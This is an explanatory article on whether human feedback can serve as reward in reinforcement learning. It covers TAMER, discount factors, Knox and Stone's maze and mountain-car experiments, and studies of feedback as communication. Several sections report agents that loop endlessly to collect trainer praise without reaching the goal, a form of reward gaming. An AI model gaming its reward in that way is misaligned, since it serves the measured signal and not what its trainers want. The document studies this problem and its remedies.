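# Whether human feedback can be modelled as reward maximised over long horizons

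## What does it mean to treat human feedback as reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest score. The number it receives after each step is called the reward. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as a point for each coin in a video game or a penalty for each second a robot takes to reach its charger. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule, so researchers have let people give feedback instead, by praising or scolding the agent while it acts, rating what it did, or choosing between two samples of its behaviour. Many algorithms use this feedback, or a model fitted to it, as the reward, and the agent then learns to collect as much approval as it can over time. This relies on an assumption about what people mean when they approve or disapprove, which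 may be false.

### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, which describes its situation, such as its square on a grid. It takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

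The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones possibly counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward in the distant future weighs as much as one now. Between these values, a reward's weight shrinks with every step of delay, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A factor below 1 also keeps an endless sum finite, as the glossary of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The factor applies per step, not per second, so the same $\gamma$ can give very different horizons in seconds. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention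 a system that acts every five milliseconds with $\gamma = 0.99$. Although that factor is close to 1, a reward one second ahead keeps only 13% of its weight.

Three further quantities follow from the return. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows policy $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if it first takes action *a* and follows $\pi$ afterwards, which makes it the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

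$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. The advantage is the difference between the two values,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do in that state. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero. An asterisk marks the best possible policy, as in $V^*$ and $Q^*$. No action has a positive advantage over that policy, since nothing beats it.

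Tasks also differ in whether they end. An episodic task stops at an end state, such as a goal, and rewards in one episode do not count towards behaviour in the previous one. A continuing task has no end state, so every reward counts, subject to discounting, towards all the agent's earlier behaviour.

### Three ways of giving feedback

In the oldest set-up, a person watches the agent and reacts. The trainers in Knox and Stone's experiments had two keys, worth +1 and -1, and pressed more often to give stronger feedback. People react with a delay, so the software has to infer which action each press refers to. Knox and Stone handled this by spreading each press over several recent steps. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a finer scale, where the observer can give any value between -1 and 1 while the agent moves.

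The person can also wait until the agent has finished and rate the whole episode. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies the simplest version, a single "good" or "bad" at the end. It notes that judging a self-driving car's whole drive is easier than scoring each moment of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) adds that a person may refuse to score every step, and that users asked question after question about a product may grow impatient and therefore rate it lower. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses graded labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".

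In the third format, the person sees two short segments of behaviour and says which is better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and needed feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. A comparison yields only one bit of information, and Kharyal and colleagues object that a person who sees two poor segments can call them equal but has no way to indicate that both are poor. A rating can express this, but the person has no fixed standard to rate against, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) regards rating consistently without one as a heavy burden.

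Each feedback format has a standard translation into reward. An algorithm can use live signals directly as the reward. For ratings, Kharyal and colleagues assume that the person has a hidden reward function and that an episode in a higher class always has a higher discounted return under it. For comparisons, the usual formula assumes that the person is more likely to choose a segment when the sum of its hidden rewards is higher. A rival formula replaces this sum with regret, the shortfall against the best possible decisions. The algorithm will fit a reward function to the answers whatever the person had in mind, even if they never thought about rewards.

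### Five readings of one signal

Differences between interpretations of human feedback are easiest to see when a person gives a live signal after action *a* in state *s*. The literature contains at least five proposals for what such a signal measures.

Human feedback may be the reward $r(s,a)$, a rating of the current step alone, so the agent has to work out the consequences. Early systems that used feedback this way include Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online community, and a learner in a virtual kitchen, which added the trainer's signals to the environment's rewards and maximised the discounted total. Zhang and colleagues report on a later system of this kind, in which approval counted as +0.5, disapproval as -0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful behaviour while the trainer was consistent and got worse when the trainer was not.

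The signal may instead be an action value. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button. The signal would then be a complete judgement of recent behaviour, so adding up future signals would be unnecessary. Their framework, TAMER, therefore picks the action it predicts will receive the most immediate approval. Kaufmann and colleagues, among other later authors, equate the signal in this framework with $Q^*(s,a)$, the action value under the best policy. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, also distinguishes this kind of signal from ordinary reward.

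A more modest proposal is that the person only marks the action as correct or incorrect. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as a direct label on the policy and allow for mistakes. Let $C$ be the probability that the trainer labels an action rightly, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for that action in that state. The probability that the action is good is then

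$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

If a trainer is right 80% of the time, one approving label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, and two more approving than disapproving labels give 94%. Zhang and colleagues classify this method as treating feedback as reward. That seems wrong, because the formula only counts labels for one action in one state and doesn't sum over later steps.

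A fourth view is that human feedback signals an action's advantage over the agent's current policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that when people comment on behaviour ("that was good"), they judge it relative to how the agent has been doing, and it bases the algorithm COACH on this idea. A trainer might therefore praise a beginner for a step but criticise an expert for the same one. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adopts this view and calls such feedback mathematically distinct from reward, but cites only MacGlashan and colleagues as evidence.

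Finally, the person may judge the performance as a whole. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the agent sees the total reward at the end of an episode and the list of states and actions it went through. One total isn't enough to work out the reward for each step, but the algorithm can estimate these rewards from many totals over different routes by least squares, finding the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed scores. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) describes the purpose of redistributing a total across steps as turning the problem back into an ordinary one with a reward for every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) covers the intermediate case, where the agent receives feedback on each of several segments of an episode. The approach still assumes that a person's overall score is the sum of rewards for the individual steps.

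### The corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor three steps from its goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, the episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal, for a return of -3.

A step towards the goal has reward -1 and leaves the agent two steps from the goal, so its action value is -1 - 2 = -3. Its advantage over the best policy is 0, because the best policy takes the same step. A step away also has reward -1 but leaves the agent four steps from the goal, so its action value is -1 - 4 = -5. Its advantage is -2, because the agent takes one extra step out and another back.

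The advantage changes if the agent is less competent. Suppose the corridor extends far behind the agent, and it steps the wrong way one time in four. It then moves half a cell closer to the goal per step on average, so it needs two steps for every cell. Its value is -6 from its current cell, -4 from one cell nearer and -8 from one cell further away. A step towards the goal has an action value of -5, which is 1 better than the agent's average of -6, and a step away has an action value of -9, which is 3 worse.

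| What the signal measures | Step towards the goal | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | -1 | -1 |
| Action value under the best policy | -3 | -5 |
| Label | correct | incorrect |
| Advantage, if the agent already walks straight | 0 | -2 |
| Advantage, if the agent errs one time in four | +1 | -3 |
| Share of the total score | -1 | -1 |

The last row follows from two walks. The direct walk takes three steps towards the goal and scores -3. The other takes four steps towards the goal and one away, and scores -5. If all steps in the same direction earn the same reward, both totals fit only if a step earns -1 whether it goes towards the goal or away from it.

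The immediate reward is the same for both steps, although any observer could tell them apart. A trainer could say "minus one" after every step regardless of direction, and an agent with a long horizon would learn the way to the goal from that, but it would be a strange way to teach. Someone who frowns only when the agent turns round has already taken the extra steps into account, so the frown cannot be the reward in the table.

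### The same signals over different horizons

Action value, label and advantage all rank the step towards the goal above the step away from it. This ranking is enough for a myopic agent. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2009 that a learned model of the trainer is good enough if it orders the actions in each state correctly. Problems arise when an agent adds the signals up.

Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. A myopic agent walks straight to the goal and collects 3. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ walks to the last cell before the goal but never enters the goal. Entering earns 1 and ends the episode, while stepping back and forth forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 4.7. With the same trainer and the same signals, the agent enters the goal if its discount factor is below about 0.62 and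 loops if it is above. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) appears to prove the opposite. It shows that an agent which maximises the discounted sum of correct-or-incorrect labels ends up with exactly the policy the trainer had in mind, since every wrong action removes a term from $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. But that series is infinite, whereas in the corridor the labels stop when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent instead returned to its starting cell and the task continued, the straight walk would again be the best choice for any $\gamma$ below 1. Whether labels can stand in for reward thus depends on whether the task continues after the goal, which the trainer may not know.

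The opposite error is also possible. If the signals are rewards, a myopic agent in the corridor has no reason to prefer either direction. Shah and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where TAMER did badly on one-step rewards while Q-learning, a standard algorithm that computes long-run value from immediate rewards, did well. They also give a five-state example in which the right decision depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. One direction gives a reward of 4 immediately and 10 a step later, while the other gives 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. The first is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, and the second is better when it is below.

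Knox and Stone's 2014 article distinguishes two objectives that ordinary reinforcement learning can treat as one. The learning objective is the quantity the agent maximises, such as the discounted sum of human signals. The task objective is what the trainer wants done. An agent can maximise the learning objective perfectly and still fail at the task, as the agent in front of the goal does, so a better optimiser would not help.

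A short horizon is not always the safer choice. With $\gamma = 0$, the trainer can convey which action to take but not the goal of the task, and so has to micromanage. With $\gamma = 1$, a very simple signal would be enough: 0 for reaching the goal and -1 for everything else. An agent with a model of its surroundings could then find a new route when the usual one is blocked, or a better route than the trainer knew. But these benefits depend on people giving signals of that sort. Knox and Stone advise fitting the discount factor to the signals people do give, because some algorithms and trainers may stay incompatible even after instruction and practice.

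## What happens when an agent maximises live human reward over a long horizon?

Knox and Stone's advice to fit the discount factor to the signals people give comes from six experiments they published between 2012 and 2014. In each one, an agent learned to predict a trainer's approval and then maximised the predicted approval over a short or long horizon. Agents with long horizons mostly failed at tasks that end at a goal, because they could earn more approval by delaying the goal. When the experimenters let the task continue after the goal, long horizons worked well in a small maze, and some agents learned more than the route their trainers had taught them.

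### TAMER and VI-TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a program that predicts human approval. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tested it on Tetris. The agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

TAMER first spreads each key press over recent steps, using a probability distribution $f$ for the trainer's delay. It gives each recent step $i$ a share of the press equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step:

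$$c_i = \int_{\text{step } i} f(\tau - u)\, du$$

Here $\tau$ is the time of the press and $u$ runs over the duration of the step. In Knox and Stone's maze experiments, each step lasted 0.8 seconds and the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds. A press 0.25 seconds into a step therefore referred to a moment between 0.15 seconds before the step began and 0.1 seconds after it began, so the previous step got 60% of the credit and the current one 40%. Each step's label $h$ is the sum of its shares of all the presses, so a burst of presses produces a larger label.

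TAMER then fits a model $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$ that predicts the label from the state and the action. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write out a common version in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$ that describe the situation. After each labelled step the weights $w$ move a little way towards correcting the error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(h - \hat{R}_H(s,a)\bigr)\,\phi(s,a)$$

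The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. This rule gives recent labels more weight than old ones, which helps if the trainer's standards change during the session. The designer also has to decide how the agent treats steps without feedback. Knox and Stone's maze agent counted a step without a press as a label of 0, while Li and colleagues' agent stopped learning until the next press.

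Finally, TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted label in the current state, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) repeats the argument from the trainer's foresight and adds that human feedback is frequent and almost immediate, whereas ordinary rewards may be rare and delayed. It also acknowledges that people judge imperfectly and get tired.

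To test other discount factors, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which keeps the first two parts of TAMER but plans ahead when it chooses an action. It uses value iteration, a standard planning method that goes through all the states again and again and updates the value of each:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[\hat{R}_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, which the planner has to know in advance. The agent takes the action with the largest value in the square brackets. At $\gamma = 0$ the second term vanishes and the agent behaves like TAMER. In the maze, the planner made 40 passes through all the states during every step, so it adjusted to a change in the reward model within a few steps. If such an agent fails at a high $\gamma$, the cause is therefore probably the objective rather than poor planning.

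Designers of earlier systems had chosen short horizons without comparing the alternatives. Engineers who write the reward function themselves rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of six earlier projects with human trainers, partly by writing to the researchers. Two projects with episodic tasks had used 0.75 and 0.9, and four with continuing tasks had used 0.7, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99. The project that used 0.99 was the system with five-millisecond steps, so its horizon was still short in seconds.

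### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone attribute the preference for short horizons to positive circuits, such as the loop in the corridor. If the trainer's signals around a loop have a positive sum, the agent can collect that sum on every lap. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from circling has no upper limit, while reaching the goal of an episodic task stops the rewards and leaves a finite total. The best policy therefore never enters the goal, however much the trainer praises the last step. Researchers who added hand-written bonuses to speed up learning had already encountered such loops in the 1990s. Knox and Stone connected them with human approval and with whether a task ends.

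With a discount factor below 1, the return from circling is finite but can still be large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step has a return of $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$.

The trainer in the earlier corridor example gave nothing for a step away from the goal. Suppose a stricter trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and -0.5 for each step back, and the goal ends the episode. An agent two steps from the goal can finish, for a return of $1 + \gamma$. It can also shuttle forever between the cells one and two steps away, earning 1, then -0.5, then 1 again. The return $L$ from shuttling is the value of one round trip plus $L$ itself, discounted by two steps:

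$$L = 1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Shuttling is better when $L > 1 + \gamma$. This simplifies to $\gamma^2 + \gamma > 1.5$, which holds for $\gamma$ above $(\sqrt{7}-1)/2$, or about 0.82.

| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from shuttling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 25.4 |
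| 1 | 2.0 | no limit |

The trainer could try to stop the loop with extra praise at the goal, but the final step would have to be worth about 25 key presses at $\gamma = 0.99$, and no number is enough at $\gamma = 1$. It would take less to punish each step back almost as hard as the trainer praises each step forward, since the loop is no longer worthwhile once the penalty for a step back is 0.97 or more. But the trainer would have to do this for every loop in the task, and Knox and Stone doubt that people can teach that way without strain.

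The loop would also disappear if every signal were a quarter of a point lower, so that a step forward earned 0.75 and a step back -0.75. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero lies on the scale. Trainers cannot take this into account if they don't know the scale, and Knox and Stone did not tell their trainers what numbers the two keys stood for.

### How positive trainers are

Positive circuits are more likely if people praise more than they criticise. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, about 70% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Over the session, 45 of the 46 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers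 had agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and often not even one, yet these trainers also gave more positive than negative reward.

Other studies find a weaker or less consistent bias towards positive feedback. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024), 14 people taught an agent in a grid world by saying "yes" or "no". As a group they said "yes" significantly more often than "no", but the difference was significant for only five of them individually. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm, half of which showed plain failures. Positive signals outnumbered negative ones by 1.7 to 1 on average when the robot had a neutral face and by 2.65 to 1 when it had a cute one, although the difference between the faces could be due to chance (p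 = 0.061).

The largest sample shows almost no bias towards positive feedback. Li and colleagues had 561 museum visitors train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario, and 52% of the 207,097 feedback signals they analysed were positive. In a navigation task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), most early signals were negative, and the trainer gave almost no feedback once the agent behaved correctly.

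Human teaching therefore does not always show the strong positive bias found in the Tetris and mountain-car records. However, a trainer whose feedback is not positive overall can still create a positive circuit, because this takes only one loop in which reward exceeds punishment.

### Long horizons in tasks that end

In their first experiment, Knox and Stone froze the reward model learned from each of the 19 mountain-car trainers and let a reinforcement learner maximise it at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. After thousands of attempts, all 19 models gave the worst possible performance at $\gamma = 1$, and 18 did so at $\gamma = 0.99$. With every model, the learners collected more predicted human reward per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Many learners did well at first, but their performance then collapsed.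 The experimenters watched five of the cars trained at $\gamma = 1$, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

These people had trained a myopic agent, though, and might have given different signals to one that looked ahead. In the second experiment, people trained each agent live at the discount factor under test. The 42 trainers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, taught a robot frog to find water in a 30-cell maze where the shortest route took 19 steps. They were told to use reward and punishment to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, and that trainers of the better half of the robots would be paid more. They decided for themselves how to reward it. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or after 300 steps.

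Performance fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) or $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006). The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant. There were only seven to ten people per discount factor, but the ratios of reward to punishment are consistent with this trend. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio than all the others. The highest ratio at which an agent still reached the water fell as $\gamma$ rose.

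Trainers also adapted their feedback to the agent. Every trainer of a myopic agent gave more reward than punishment, while most trainers of agents with $\gamma$ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One person training an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that the reward key had little effect: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Because the maze has few cells, Knox and Stone could search each trained reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, including half of the models from people who had given more punishment than reward. In the seven models without a positive circuit, the trainer's positive signals added up to less than 63% of the negative ones.

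The count describes models frozen at the end of training. A live trainer who sees the frog pacing up and down can start to punish it, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that people change their feedback on an action depending on how the agent has been behaving. But to get the frog out of a loop, the trainer has to notice the loop, outweigh the praise already in the model and avoid creating another loop elsewhere. Few trainers managed this within 300 steps when the discount factor was high.

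### Letting the task continue

A designer could avoid positive circuits by making all reward signals negative, so that every step is penalised and reaching the goal ends the penalties. Knox and Stone rejected this because the program would need prior information that every end state is a goal. Instead, they made the task continuing, so that the step into the goal returns the agent to the start and later praise counts towards that step.

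In the corridor with signals of +1 and -0.5, suppose reaching the goal returns the agent to a position two steps away from it. An agent that keeps walking forward then earns +1 at every step, for a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that return is 100, compared with about 25 for shuttling.

More generally, adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the same constant adds $c(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1})$ to the value of a route of $n$ steps. Longer routes gain more when $c$ is positive, so a generous trainer rewards delay. The result for continuing tasks assumes that the trainer adds the same constant to every reward. If the trainer is more generous at some steps than others, the agent could still keep repeating a loop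 that earns more per step than the full route.

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) repeated the maze experiment with the continuing task and 107 usable trainers, at least 20 for each discount factor. Below $\gamma = 1$, success no longer depended on the discount factor, and the share of agents that reached the water all five times was highest at 0.99. Agents with $\gamma = 1$ did somewhat worse (p = 0.057), as expected, because undiscounted sums in an endless task grow without limit. For $\gamma$ up to 0.9, generous trainers no longer harmed their agents, and more positive feedback was associated with more success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful long-horizon learning from live human reward in a task with steps of ordinary length. A further group of 22 trainers at $\gamma = 0.99$ had similar success.

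The two maze experiments used different groups of people, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Whether the task ends does not affect a myopic agent, so its results should have been the same in both, but it did slightly worse in the second. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29) and was too small to explain the change at high discount factors.

A long horizon is of little use if the agent learns only the moves its trainer approved of. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct step and -1 for every other step conveys a policy but nothing about the goal, and several participants said they trained in roughly this way. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful agents had learned, counting an agent as successful if it had reached the water five times within 300 steps.

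They first started the agents from ten cells that were off the usual route. Of the 19 successful agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 reached the water from every one of these cells within 100 steps, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Agents with different discount factors may have visited these cells to different extents during training, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

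The experimenters then blocked the best route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way, compared with one of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$, one of 12 at $\gamma = 1$, and none below 0.9. An agent needs to predict that something valuable lies beyond the obstacle to find the detour, so the nine had learned about the goal from people who had mostly been giving feedback on individual steps, while the other ten may have learned only the route.

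### Planning only near the agent

VI-TAMER can update every state many times a second because the task has only 30 states. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can reach soon, as most standard reinforcement learning algorithms do. To test the effect of this, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current position and updates only the values along those paths.

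On the continuing task with $\gamma = 0.99$, this agent did much worse. It needed a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and was significantly less likely to reach it ten times within the session (p = 0.0001). One group had 19 trainers and the other had 22.

Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' mostly positive feedback is again part of the cause. Because all values start at zero, positive feedback makes nearby states look better than distant ones that the planner has not yet updated. The agent therefore stays where it is and updates the same states again. It rarely gets near the water, so the trainer rarely has a chance to praise the steps that lead there. In maps of the learned values, cells far from the agent's path often still had a value of zero, which fits this account. Starting with high values everywhere would make the agent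 explore, but it would then ignore its trainer for a long time, and the trainer might give up.

With this planner, agents did not clearly do better on the continuing task than on the episodic one. They may have been less stable on the episodic task, where 7 of the 9 agents that found the shortest route early on later got worse, compared with 4 of 11 on the continuing task (p = 0.09).

Knox and Stone also turned mountain car into a continuing task and used the 19 frozen reward models to train a learner that likewise updates mainly nearby states. The change to a continuing task improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per attempt at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. Performance was best at 0.7, though not significantly better than a fully myopic agent's, so a moderate horizon did no harm in this task. Long horizons still failed, with poor performance at discount factors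 above 0.9.

### Adding a way to fail

The last of the six experiments added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. Many real tasks also combine a goal with a failure to avoid, such as driving somewhere without crashing. In the simpler maze, a trainer can get the agent to the water using only punishment, because reaching the water ends the episode. This doesn't work with the pit, because the agent can end the episode sooner by falling in.

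All agents had $\gamma = 0.99$, and each of four groups had 14 to 16 trainers. VI-TAMER again did better on the continuing task than on the episodic one by all three of Knox and Stone's measures of success (p between 0.013 and less than 0.0001). But on the episodic task, the agent that planned only over nearby states reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did (p = 0.04), probably because a weaker planner fails to find some of the positive circuits. Better planning can therefore make an agent worse at its task when its learning objective is wrong.

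### How far the results reach

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent that may have to learn a task with a goal either be myopic or experience the task as continuing. They favour the myopic agent in practice because large tasks will force most programs to plan locally.

The evidence comes from two toy tasks. The maze had 30 cells and fully predictable moves, and the planner knew its layout. Trainers had two keys and about three minutes, and the groups were small. Knox and Stone say that different instructions, reward values for the keys or interfaces might change the results. Adding a constant to these values can create or remove a loop with positive total reward in an episodic task, even if the trainer does exactly the same thing. The mathematical argument applies to mazes of any size. If a loop has positive total reward and the task ends at the goal, a high enough discount factor makes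 repeating the loop better than reaching the goal. How often real feedback contains such loops in larger tasks remains an empirical question, because the maze results come from 42 people in a single maze.

Later systems mostly kept the short horizon. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extends the method to much larger state spaces with a deep neural network as the reward model. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that Deep TAMER still takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The same survey describes DQN-TAMER, which trains a TAMER agent alongside a standard reinforcement learner and acts on a weighted average of their two policies. The standard learner handles long-term planning, and no part of the system adds up the human signals over time.

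Li and colleagues describe a general form of TAMER that allows any discount factor, but they set it to 0 in their own study. In a trial where one of the researchers was the trainer, their Mario agent reached a score of 120 in 12 episodes, while a standard learner needed about 500 episodes to reach a similar score. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) does plan over the learned human reward, and combines this with demonstrations by the trainer.

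Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, name positive circuits as one of the main difficulties in learning from human feedback. They trained a robot's arm to follow a repeating movement, using feedback keys worth +1 and -0.5. The same values produced the loop in the corridor, but a repeating movement has no goal at which the rewards stop, so the agent has no reason to delay finishing.

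Eggers and colleagues tried to fix the problem within TAMER. Their version compares the trainer's feedback with the environment's reward and, if the trainer praises too many poor actions, randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a brief test in a small simulated world where two thirds of the feedback was positive, it scored higher than plain TAMER but did not reach a positive score within ten episodes. The fix addresses a different fault, because TAMER is myopic and the sum of future praise cannot draw it into a loop. TAMER can get stuck only if wrong actions have the highest predicted feedback in the states along the loop. The fix also needs a reward function for the task, which designers usually lack when they turn to human trainers.

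## Do people mean their rewards to be collected or to be read as comments?

Knox and Stone showed that ordinary praise can trap a far-sighted agent in a loop, but their results leave open what the trainers meant by the praise. A trainer may offer praise as an incentive, expecting the agent to seek more of it, or as a comment telling the agent that it has just done the right thing. When parents give a toddler sweets for using the toilet, they may hope the child will think "this is a good way to get sweets" or "this must be what they want me to do". *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) turned these possibilities into rival hypotheses about the learner a teacher expects. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested them on more than 600 further people. Most of the feedback suited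 a learner that reads rewards as comments, and teachers kept giving such feedback when the learner exploited their rewards.

### Two models of the learner

One hypothesis is that teachers expect the learner to maximise reward. Such a learner is a standard reinforcement learner that treats the feedback $f$ as its reward, so in each state it takes the action with the highest action value $Q^*(s,a)$.

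On the other hypothesis, teachers expect a learner that assumes they have a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind and treats each signal as evidence about it. This learner gives every candidate policy a starting probability, the prior $P(\pi^*)$, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each signal:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of states, actions and feedback. In each state, the learner adds up, for each action, the probabilities of the policies that would choose it, and takes the action with the largest total.

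The learner also needs a formula for how teachers comment. In the 2019 experiments, feedback ranged from -1 to +1, and the formula made positive feedback more likely after a correct action and negative feedback more likely after a wrong one:

$$P(f \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta f}}, \qquad P(f \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta f}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the value used in the experiments, praise of +0.5 is 2.7 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. If the learner has three possible actions in a state and no idea which is right, one such signal raises the probability of the praised action from 33% to 58%. A scolding of -0.5 would instead lower it to 16%, and a signal of 0 would leave it unchanged. A reward maximiser, by contrast, treats a step without feedback as one that earned nothing, so an action that used to earn praise loses value.

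How far the second learner generalises depends on its prior. One version gave equal probability to all 2,592 policies possible in the experimental task, so praise in one place taught it nothing about other places. Another considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each place were worth -1, 0 or +1, so feedback about one place could change its beliefs about the rest.

The 2015 paper used a simpler second learner, which takes the action with the best feedback in the current state. A reward maximiser with $\gamma = 0$ does the same. A teacher who imagines a myopic reward maximiser would therefore give the same feedback as one who is commenting, so the experiments can separate the hypotheses only if teachers expect a reward maximiser to look ahead.

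### A path with a loop in it

The two learners also behave alike when the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press. They can behave differently when the learner can return to an earlier position, because a positive circuit misleads only the reward maximiser. Ho and colleagues designed their task, a three-by-three grid, to allow such returns. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, which takes four steps. The other four tiles are a garden it should stay out of.

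Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for every right move, including a step out of the garden, and -0.5 for every wrong one. A dog that is one step along the path can go up, right, down into the garden and left to where it started, earning three rewards and one punishment per lap. At $\gamma = 0.9$, circling forever earns a total discounted reward of about 2.6, compared with about 1.8 for walking into the house, even if the last step earns +1. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise reward would have to withhold rewards until it reached the house, or punish wrong moves much harder.

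In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk judged 24 single moves, which covered every direction the dog could take from every tile. A different dog made each move, so participants had no history with any of them. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (-1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

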